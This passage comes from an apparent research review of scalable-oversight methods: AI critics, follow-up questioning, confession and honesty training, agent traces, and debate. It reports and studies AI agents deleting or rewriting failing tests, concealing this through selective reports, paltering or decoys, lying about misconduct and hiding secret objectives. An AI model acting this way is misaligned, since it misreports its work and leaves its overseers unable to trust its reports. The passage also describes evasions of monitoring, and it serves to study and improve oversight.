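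Indirect evidence suggests that assistance did help labelers find omissions. Most of the model's critiques were about relevant information from the passage that a summary left out, and assistance increased this kind of criticism the most. Critiques about inaccuracy increased less. However, most of the additional critiques were minor, so labelers may not have found many more omissions that would affect a decision.

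Assisted labelers might also have found more flaws because they accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers and 73% from unassisted ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, so assistance added roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones.

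On the model's own summaries, labelers found something to criticize in 54% of cases without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had established which of these summaries were flawed, so the percentages are not detection rates. Saunders and his co-authors acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look the same as a good critique of a poor one. Their experiment therefore gives a detection rate for planted flaws but no false-alarm rate.

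The help added almost no time to the readers' work. In an earlier trial, labelers took about 6.3 minutes per summary with or without eight critiques to read, but wrote 1.31 critiques with them and 0.74 without. The researchers also tried attaching quotations to the critiques, with buttons that scrolled to the right place in the text. Labelers found no more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute. Highlighting wording shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much. A pointer to the right line should save far more time on a record much longer than these passages, though the experiment didn't test that.

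### Finding bugs in code

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. The 2022 model had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote. Its successor, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that people rate highly.

People can't reliably rate a critique if they don't know what it missed. Contractors therefore inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and checked that an existing critic overlooked it in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. A separate model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that this model would rank highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much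 worse on the researchers' automated evaluations.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took a median of 50 minutes per review. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons. The researchers attributed the humans' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews and secondarily to gaps in specialist knowledge. They say that better human reviewers surely exist.

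The main drawback was invented problems. Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more imaginary bugs and more trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

$$R+\lambda h,$$

where $R$ is the predicted human rating, $h$ is the number of places in the code the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A higher $\lambda$ catches more bugs and raises more false alarms. The researchers did not know which setting would help human readers most. As the release decision showed, the answer depends on whether the reader halts everything at a flag or spends a few minutes checking it.

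CriticGPT also worked in a team with human reviewers, who started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they were no more thorough but contained fewer invented problems. Raters preferred the team's review to an unaided human's in 60.4% of comparisons, slightly less often than they preferred CriticGPT's, though that difference is within the margin of error. Because the reviewers mostly deleted comments, they removed false alarms but did little to supply facts that CriticGPT had overlooked.

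In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a human checked the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. A second reviewer without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

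For selective summaries, the format of the critiques matters as much as these rates. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, but an omission has no text in the answer to quote. Saunders and his co-authors asked for supporting quotations from the passage when the complaint was missing coverage, and from the summary when it was inaccuracy. CriticGPT also saw only the question and the answer. A programmer can spot a missing security check from general knowledge, but a critic needs the log to learn that an agent deleted 37 tests.

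### Detecting a flaw without naming it

A model may detect that a summary is poor without describing what is wrong with it. Saunders and his co-authors call this the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between a model's ability to judge whether an answer has any flaw and its ability to describe a flaw in words that a person accepts.

To measure the gap, the researchers had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model's own yes-or-no judgment rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person rated the severity of each valid criticism, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious one. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques fail to convey. For summaries, the first method did pick better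 answers, and the gap stayed about the same size as models grew. On simple arithmetic and a reading-comprehension test, the critique method did better, perhaps because whoever checks a critique also supplies some information.

In a further test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the model's yes-or-no judgment identified the honest one more accurately than its critiques did. Generating more critiques and scoring each summary by the most convincing one helped, but accuracy still plateaued below that of the yes-or-no judgment.

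The gap doesn't prove that the model left out a specific criticism. It might have rated a summary poorly because it recognized the style of a labeler whose summaries tended to be poor, without identifying a flaw. McAleese and his co-authors found that critics could also catch bugs when classifiers failed. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A yes-or-no judgment therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what a critic can find, and the researchers left the size of the gap as an open question.

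*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check a critic's explanation of an error against an expert's. It contains five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Some solutions are correct and others contain errors, most of which experts have located or described. Models had to say whether a solution was flawed and then identify the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o judged whether solutions were flawed about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it was worse at identifying the errors.

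Models did worst at identifying the problem in arguments about code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified it in 40% of cases, compared with an expert baseline of 26%, though experts disagreed considerably about what the problem was. On difficult medical questions, the best model named 80% of the errors and a single clinician named 34%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Another model graded the answers. The datasets mostly contain faulty reasoning that is present in the text, so they provide little evidence about how well models notice missing facts.

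A critic can do harm if it correctly flags an agent's report as unreliable but gives the wrong reason. Suppose the manager reads a critique saying that the agent may have misread a configuration file. She opens the log, sees that the agent read the file correctly, and releases the software with more confidence than before. A study that measured only whether the critic's verdict was correct would count this as a success.

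### A critic with the summarizer's weights

Saunders and his co-authors trained a single model to write summaries, judge them and critique them, so the critic had access to whatever the summarizer had learned. If the summarizer can recognize that deleted tests matter, so can the critic, whereas a weaker critic might not notice anything odd in the same log line. In the 2022 experiments, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they were also better at finding flaws in their own summaries.

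But models that share weights also share blind spots, as two copies of one model do when they read the same log. The discriminator-critique gap also shows that a critic can have relevant information and still not express it. The manager might read only about a typing error in the critique while the same model's yes-or-no score indicates a serious problem. She would do well to see both, and to open the log when the score is bad but the critique is trivial.

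Training can make this worse. The 2022 model learned to write critiques from human examples, so it had no incentive to protect its own summaries. A model rewarded when readers accept its summaries could learn to write critiques that omit the same damaging fact as the summary. Saunders et al. describe a related danger that can arise without this incentive. If a model can write good answers but can't explain what is wrong with worse ones, training on critiques will favor answers that look good to people but aren't.

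### Whether the reader decides better

Both OpenAI teams also tried to measure whether critiques improve readers' choices, with little success. Saunders and his co-authors first asked labelers to pick the best of several answers, then compared their choices with the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made the choices significantly more accurate, but model-written critiques produced only small improvements, within the noise. The team then switched to counting flaws, where effects were easier to observe.

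McAleese and his co-authors gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, along with critiques of both. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart but generated only one critique of each. They also used an early critic without the search over 28 candidates, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better. An agent that drafts many reports and submits the one that draws the fewest objections would put a critic at the same disadvantage.

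A reader's expectations can also make a check fail. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants stated their initial confidence, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them evaluate its answer.

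Participants with this guidance chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers without reading them.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Readers of a selective summary can easily make the same mistake, because nothing in the summary is false.

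The poor quality of the guidance partly explains this result. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer. Compared with participants who had no guidance, guided participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was right and just as far toward it when it was wrong. A list of things to look up is a weaker aid than a critique that names an error, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from better critics. But it shows that help with checking an answer can fail when the model that made the mistake also guides the search for it.

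The same paper offers a warning about experiments that seem to show people and models working well together. Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people who could talk with a model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. In the data from a test of factual knowledge, Recchia and his co-authors found that participants were right most often when they hadn't talked with the model at all, and less often in longer conversations. They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. That strategy yields

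$$0.30+0.70\times0.70=79\%,$$

which beats the model without the person catching a single mistake on a question they couldn't already answer. A test of a critic should therefore ask whether readers do better than they would by simply deferring.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

How an assistant presents its findings affects whether they improve the reader's judgment. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while a majority vote of unaided people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

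The researchers then gave the human raters different kinds of help with these hard sentences. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters saw search results and selected quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. If the cutoff for hard sentences stayed the same, raters must have been about 85% accurate on those sentences. When raters also saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The benefit of evidence alone disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then some of the help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate.

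For the release decision, this favors showing the manager the log line that records the deletion before telling her to wait. But this is harder to do with omissions than with false sentences, because someone has to choose which lines of a long log to show her, and that choice can mislead her in the same way as the report.

Evidence doesn't always protect a reader either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they had advice from a language model. A supporting citation made the advice more persuasive whether or not the advice was correct. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time if it came with a citation and 34% if it didn't. Physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time if it came with a citation and 92% if it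 didn't. These physicians saw evidence attached to a verdict, while the raters in the Gemini study saw evidence alone, which may explain the different results.

Explanations had a better effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only a model's answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. The second group agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. The explanations probably helped because these questions, unlike a selective summary, contain everything a reader needs to check an explanation.

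Another risk is that readers who share one critic may all focus on the points it raises and miss what it misses, even if they would have noticed different things on their own. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The decision was rejection both times, and four ratings are very weak evidence. The oversights that readers share may well include missing facts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

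## Experiments on follow-up questions

A follow-up question can uncover different things depending on whether it is answered by the coding agent that wrote the report, a separate model that has read the log, or a tool that searches the log. In each case, a dishonest author can still hide things from the manager, though by different means.

### Who answers the question

When the manager asks about the deleted tests, the agent that wrote the report can lie, though this is risky if someone checks the log. It can also give a true reply that avoids the question, or say that it doesn't know, which is sometimes true. Yang and colleagues note that when work runs over several sessions, an agent that resumes it with a fresh context depends on records of earlier sessions. If the manager asks on Thursday, she may be questioning a new copy of the model that has only Wednesday's notes. If those notes omit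 the deletion, the copy will deny it in good faith.

A separate model has no incentive to defend the report, but the agent wrote much of what that model reads. A coding agent's log mixes commands and their results with the agent's commentary. If the commentary describes the deletion as "cleaning up obsolete tests", the separate model may repeat that description to the manager. Yang and his co-authors cite evidence that models acting as judges can rely on superficial signs of completion, such as a confident closing message. It would be safer for the separate model to answer using only the commands and results.

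A search tool returns lines from the log without interpreting them, so the author can hide a fact only by keeping it out of the log or by recording it in words that the search won't match. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a test case that shows how the second method could work. A model reviews a colleague's code, and the people managing the release will read only the model's note. The code fails one of its 13 tests, but the colleague has added a file that drops the failing test, so the results show 12 passes. She describes the file as diagnostics that nobody needs to review. A search for "deleted" or "disabled" might well find nothing, but comparing the number of tests before and after she added the file would reveal that one is missing.

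### Direct questions between people

Negotiation researchers have studied how questions affect deception when one side knows of a fault and gains by keeping quiet about it. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two studies. Direct questions reduced deception in the first, which had 80 participants. In the second, with 74 pairs of negotiators, they were particularly effective against omissions but may have increased outright lies. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) describes one of these negotiations, the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who didn't ask a direct question never learned of the fault.

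Replacing omissions with lies helps a reader who can check the answers against the source record, but it may leave a reader who can't check them worse off, because she now has an explicit false assurance to rely on.

Schweitzer and Croson compared asking with not asking, while Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of asking in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*. In one experiment, 219 people sold a used iPod over online chat and earned 5% of the selling price. The iPod had twice frozen for no known reason and lost all its music. A script posing as the buyer sent one of three questions. "What can you tell me about it?" doesn't mention problems, "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" implies that the iPod has none, and "What problems does it have?" implies that it has some.

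In a face-to-face version, 101 people played a hiring manager and expected an extra dollar if the job candidate accepted the offer. They had read that staff were still complaining about the company's culture after a lawsuit. The candidate, who worked for the researchers, asked what the culture was like, suggested that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, or asked how many there had been. In the third experiment, an online survey, 900 people imagined a job interview and answered a question about taking false sick days, gossiping about a coworker, or using work time for personal email. The table gives the share of people who admitted the problem.

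| Experiment | People | Question mentions no problem | Question assumes there is none | Question assumes there is one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about habits at work | 900 | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Meeting with a job candidate | 101 | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Online sale of an iPod | 219 | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |

The survey's rates are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't know who had done these things. In the other two experiments everyone had a problem to admit, so the percentages are detection rates. In the iPod sale, a question that mentioned problems raised the rate by 53 points, even though it invited a denial. A question that assumed there were problems raised it by another 28 points.

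Most sellers answered the vague question with a second selective summary. Of those asked it, 93% mentioned at least one good feature, such as the protective case or the preloaded songs, compared with 23% of those asked what problems the iPod had. Sellers also rated buyers who mentioned problems as more knowledgeable, and those who assumed problems as more assertive. These impressions statistically explained part of the difference in honesty. People seem to disclose more when they suspect that the other person already knows something or will keep pressing. These experiments can't show whether a language model draws the same inference from the wording of a question.

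The experiments also provide no false-alarm rate. Everyone in the iPod sale and the job meeting had a real problem to disclose, so the researchers couldn't see whether a question that assumes a problem leads people to confess to one that doesn't exist.

### True answers that mislead

Someone facing a direct question can also avoid answering it without lying. Rogers and his co-authors study paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Among 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21% said they lied outright that often.

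In the first of the main experiments, 550 people imagined selling a car that had failed to start twice in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the participants could tell the truth or reply that it never had. The other half could tell the truth or reply that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before, at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Of those who could lie, 55% did. Of those who could give the true but misleading reply, 71% gave it, even though the researchers had set the chance of a sale at 60% after this reply and 80% after a lie. Participants thought the misleading reply was more ethical than the lie. No one could choose among all three replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would give the misleading reply if they had that choice.

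A second experiment measured the effect on the person asking. Eighty students each sold a property to a buyer who was working for the researchers. The land was worth more than 60 million dollars to a commercial developer and about 40 million to a residential one. The buyer planned commercial development, and the seller asked whether this was so. Some buyers admitted it, some lied, and others gave true replies such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

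After an honest answer, 92% of sellers believed the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8% after a true but misleading answer and 3% after a lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the honest answer, $46.5 million after the true but misleading answer and $45.2 million after the lie. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned what the buyer had actually planned.

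These sellers asked a yes-or-no question and got a reply that was neither. A fully skeptical seller, like the reader in the disclosure games, would have taken the reply as a yes, but most took it as a no. The manager could make the same mistake. Suppose she asks, "Did you delete or disable any tests?" and the agent replies, "Every test in the suite passes, and I ran the suite twice." This is true and sounds like an answer. She would do better to ask how many tests the suite had at the start and how many it has now, because a reply without both numbers would plainly avoid the question.

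### Training models to answer honestly

Language models also sometimes lie when people question them. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, mention press reports that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database and then lied about it to the user. They also cite tests in which OpenAI's model o1 mostly denied its misconduct when asked follow-up questions. Their own experiment tested whether training a model to admit small faults would make it more honest about large ones.

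Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the user asks a school-level factual question, the model answers correctly or incorrectly, and the user asks whether the answer was true. The model always answers this second question honestly. None of the conversations mentions secret goals.

The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, each with a second objective that it had to keep secret. In one it booked travel for conference visitors, but only on American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. In another it tutored a user while trying to obtain the user's email address. Afterwards the researchers questioned it with multiple-choice items that were the same for every task. They scored the answers with

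$$F_1=\frac{2PD}{P+D},$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $P$ is the share of admissions that are correct. A perfect set of answers scores 1.

Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, so it scored 0. After training, it scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a secret objective in at most 1% of the runs without one, which implies a detection rate of about 96–97%. When asked in further questions what the objective was, the untrained model revealed none of the details, while the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of them, depending on the task.

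The researchers got the best results when they started with a multiple-choice question and followed it with progressively more open ones. When they left out the multiple-choice question and asked more openly what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well than questions about secrecy, partly because overpaying for a flight isn't obviously harmful. A list of questions for coding agents should therefore ask about particular acts, such as changing a test, and leave the judgment of harm to the reader.

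In a harder version, the researchers gave the model a decoy, a harmless secondary objective that it could disclose instead of the real one. Similarly, an agent might answer the manager's questions by disclosing that it renamed two tests. On three of the four tasks, the trained model still revealed as many details of the true objective as it did without the decoy. A method that forces a model's reply to begin with words such as "My secret objective is" was less reliable. It extracted every detail from Claude Sonnet 4 without a decoy, but with one, the model mentioned the decoy in 97–100% of trials.

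Li and colleagues also tested an arrangement close to the separate model described earlier, in which an untrained GPT-4.1 did the task and the trained version answered questions about the transcript. The trained version detected secret objectives almost as well but recovered fewer of their details, and decoys became effective again. The advantage of this arrangement is that the agent doing the task needs no retraining.

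The main weakness of this evidence for the case of the deleted tests is that the model was reporting an instruction, and an agent that deletes tests because it is struggling to finish a job has no secret instruction to report. The researchers counted an admission as correct if they had given the model a secret objective, whether or not it had carried the objective out. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When the user contradicted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the objective secret was also in the system prompt, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main cause. The training did not reduce how often the model achieved its secret objectives.

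### Admissions before anyone asks

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI developed a related method called confessions in 2025. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), a model first gives its main answer and then writes a separate account of what it did. Training rewards this account for honesty, regardless of how well the model performed the task. The method reportedly missed few cases of misbehavior.

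If a single score covers both the work and the report, an agent that admits to deleting 37 tests loses credit for the work. Scoring the confession separately removes this obvious reason to conceal, because an admission no longer affects the score for the work and a denial can only lower the score for the confession. This works as long as the scorer can recognize a false confession, so the agent has most to gain from concealment where its trainers know least about what it did. The manager also doesn't have to think of a question.

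Confessions and the training in *Spilling the Beans* both change the weights that the model uses for ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model does its job.

Asking for disclosure in the original instructions may also help. In a pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small coding agent, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on tasks whose tests could not all pass. The instructions forbade editing the tests, and in some runs they added, "If the tests cannot all pass, say so." The agent reported the failure in all 12 runs with this sentence. Without it, the agent declared the work "done" in 4 of 12 runs, though its reports still disclosed the failure. The sentence therefore affected the agent's verdict, but the pilot could not show whether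 it prevents concealment, because the agent hid no failures in any of the 36 runs. Each task also contained one visible contradiction, which is much easier to report than one awkward fact among thousands of log lines.

Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for asking what it did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own conduct with their later behavior. When researchers described a situation in the abstract and asked directly, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models understated their harmful behavior and in some tests denied it almost every time. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior raised the correlation to 0.22. The manager would learn very little by asking "Do you ever delete failing tests?" and could not check the answer against a log.

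### Giving the reader the agent's steps

A reader can inspect an agent's trace instead of asking questions. A trace lists the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this with a Microsoft agent that browses the web, each with 12 technology-company employees.

The first experiment used the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which also affects the price. The interface included a chat, but just two participants used it to check the agent's work.

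The second study compared three ways of summarizing a trace. The most successful summary listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. With this design, participants correctly judged 65% of the wrong answers, compared with 39% when they saw a flowchart of the steps. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the overall process looked reasonable. One liked the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

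In the final study, each participant judged four answers with a plain trace and four with a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the plain trace and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) in both conditions. The gain came entirely from correct answers, since participants rejected two of them with the plain trace and none with the new interface.

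It did save time. Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. Overconfidence is still a particular danger with selective summaries, because a confident reader has less reason to ask questions.

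The researchers wrote the new interface's notes by hand, following the trace's own account. If the trace contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the interface put a green check mark next to it. A dishonest author's false claims could therefore appear as correct in the display that the reader uses to check them. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents another tool for checking web agents, describes a problem with links to the evidence. If an agent sorted search results by price and filtered them by location, the link may open the page without those settings, and the user has to recreate them to see what the agent saw.

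For the final study, the researchers removed the chat from both versions of the interface, and three participants suggested letting users question the agent about its reasons. A direct test of follow-up questions would give people a selective summary of an agent's work, let only half of them ask questions, and compare the two groups' decisions. Neither the negotiation experiments nor the trace studies did this.

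### Questions the reader doesn't think of

The main objection to queryable reports is that people ask only about what they already suspect. The aquarium study supports this objection, since four of its 12 participants checked the details only if something in the result looked wrong, and three had doubts but decided not to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. A selective summary is unlikely to prompt a spot check in the right place.

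In the iPod experiment, asking "What problems does it have?" got 89% of sellers to disclose the freezing, and a buyer could ask it without knowing that iPods freeze. The reader of a summary likewise only has to assume that something went wrong. However, these sellers had one serious fault to disclose, while an agent with a long log can truthfully answer with a slow build and a deprecated library and never mention the tests.

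Another answer is to ask a fixed list of questions every time. VanEpps told Knowledge at Wharton, a University of Pennsylvania business school publication, that job interviewers may want scripted questions because they might not notice how small changes in wording affect the answers. *Spilling the Beans* shows that a fixed list can work on a model that hides very different things, at least after training.

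A program can answer some of these questions from the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its log of commands. The program looks for agents that claimed the tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. It uses counts and fixed lists of words, so the agent can't give an evasive answer. But someone has to anticipate each omission, and an agent could avoid the listed acts and achieve the same effect in another way, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it always passes.

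A model could propose questions that suit the particular job. GPT-4's list of points to investigate didn't help the readers in Recchia et al.'s experiment, but GPT-4 had made the mistake itself and had no log to consult. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) provides a more suitable test, using real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Annotators mark the earlier decision that the agent should have referred to the user, along with the smallest set of evidence that shows it. A monitoring model then has to identify that decision from the session without seeing the user's objection. This tests whether a model can raise the question before the user notices a problem. However, the benchmark leaves out omissions that nobody discovered, because all the cases come from users who eventually noticed a problem.

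### Asking about the deleted tests

Suppose again that 10 of every 100 reports conceal a deletion, and that agents answer questions the way the iPod sellers did. Each time an agent admits to a deletion, the manager waits, which saves her 140,000. If she asks "How did the testing go?", she learns of 0.8 deletions on average and saves about 113,000. With "You didn't delete any tests, did you?" she learns of 6.1 and saves about 855,000. With "How many tests did you delete?" she learns of 8.9 and saves about 1,246,000.

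That calculation assumes that honest agents never confess to a deletion that didn't happen, but some models may be agreeable enough to do so. *Low-Cost Assays* tested how agents respond when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never did. An agent that goes along with the user in this way might agree that it deleted no tests when it did, or admit to deleting tests that it never touched. Each false confession costs the manager 70,000 if she waits. If six of the 90 honest agents gave one, the question that assumes a deletion would do worse than the one that assumes none.

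A question can be specific without suggesting an answer. An agreeable agent can't simply say yes to "How many tests did the suite have when you started, and how many does it have now?", and a program can check both numbers against the log. The manager should also ask which tests the agent edited, because an agent that rewrote all 37 tests so that they couldn't fail would report the same number before and after.

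## Experiments on debate between rival systems

Follow-up questions help only a reader who thinks to ask them. A rival system with access to the same record might volunteer the missing fact. Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version of this idea in the 2018 paper that proposed debate, using handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images for training classifiers. Two debaters saw a digit that was hidden from the judge. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. The debaters then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total, and the judge decided which of the two digits the pixels fitted better.

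Debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but a debater who wanted the judge to mistake a 4 for a 9 could reveal only parts that the two digits share. Pixels chosen this way are a selective summary of the image, so the experiment tests whether a rival can correct such a summary.

### Revealing a digit one pixel at a time

The researchers trained the judge, an image classifier, to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, it picked the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The judge had only two digits to choose from in each debate instead of ten, but the researchers replayed every image with each of the nine possible lies and counted it as a loss if any lie succeeded.

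These figures don't show how much the contest between debaters contributed. The honest debater's pixels would probably have helped the judge even without an opponent, since they were better chosen than random ones. The natural baseline is consultancy, in which one debater chooses all six pixels and lies half the time, but the researchers didn't test it. They did show that a judge who sees six pixels can usually get the digit right even when a skilled liar has picked three of them. Both debaters were very skilled because a program searched 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge's reactions, a more thorough search than anyone can do for an argument in ordinary language.

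The liar had to name the false digit before revealing any pixels. In a version without this rule, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A coding agent's defender could similarly change its story, first arguing that the 37 deleted tests were obsolete and then, once a rival refuted that, arguing that other tests cover the same functions. It would help if the manager made each side state its case before the exchange begins.

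The liar succeeded mostly with 8s and 9s. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. The researchers suspect this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. A 5 lacks a stroke that an 8 has, and the honest debater couldn't show the judge the empty space. Deleted tests can cause the same problem. If the debaters may quote only the final test results, the rival can't point to tests that are no longer in them. It needs the command that deleted the tests, or an earlier list of tests to compare with the results.

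Irving and his co-authors also built a version for people, in which two debaters argued about whether a photograph the judge couldn't see showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult. If Alice falsely claims that a certain pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that her claim is true, which is the same inference from silence as in the disclosure games.

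### Stories the judge cannot read

Later researchers replaced the images with long texts, mostly from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about passages. The debaters have read the passage but the judge hasn't, which imitates a situation where AI systems know more than the person supervising them.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a passage to write one convincing argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage then saw both arguments, but were no more accurate than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.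 Neither experiment compared debate with consultancy. The judges could look at the passage briefly, which let them check a little of what the debaters wrote but also made them depend on the debaters less.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, in which the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. The judges couldn't see the story at all. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters could use certified quotations, so the judge knew that the quoted words were really there. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the 2023 team attributed the difference from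 Parrish's results to three changes: the judge had no access to the story, could question the debaters, and decided when the debate ended.

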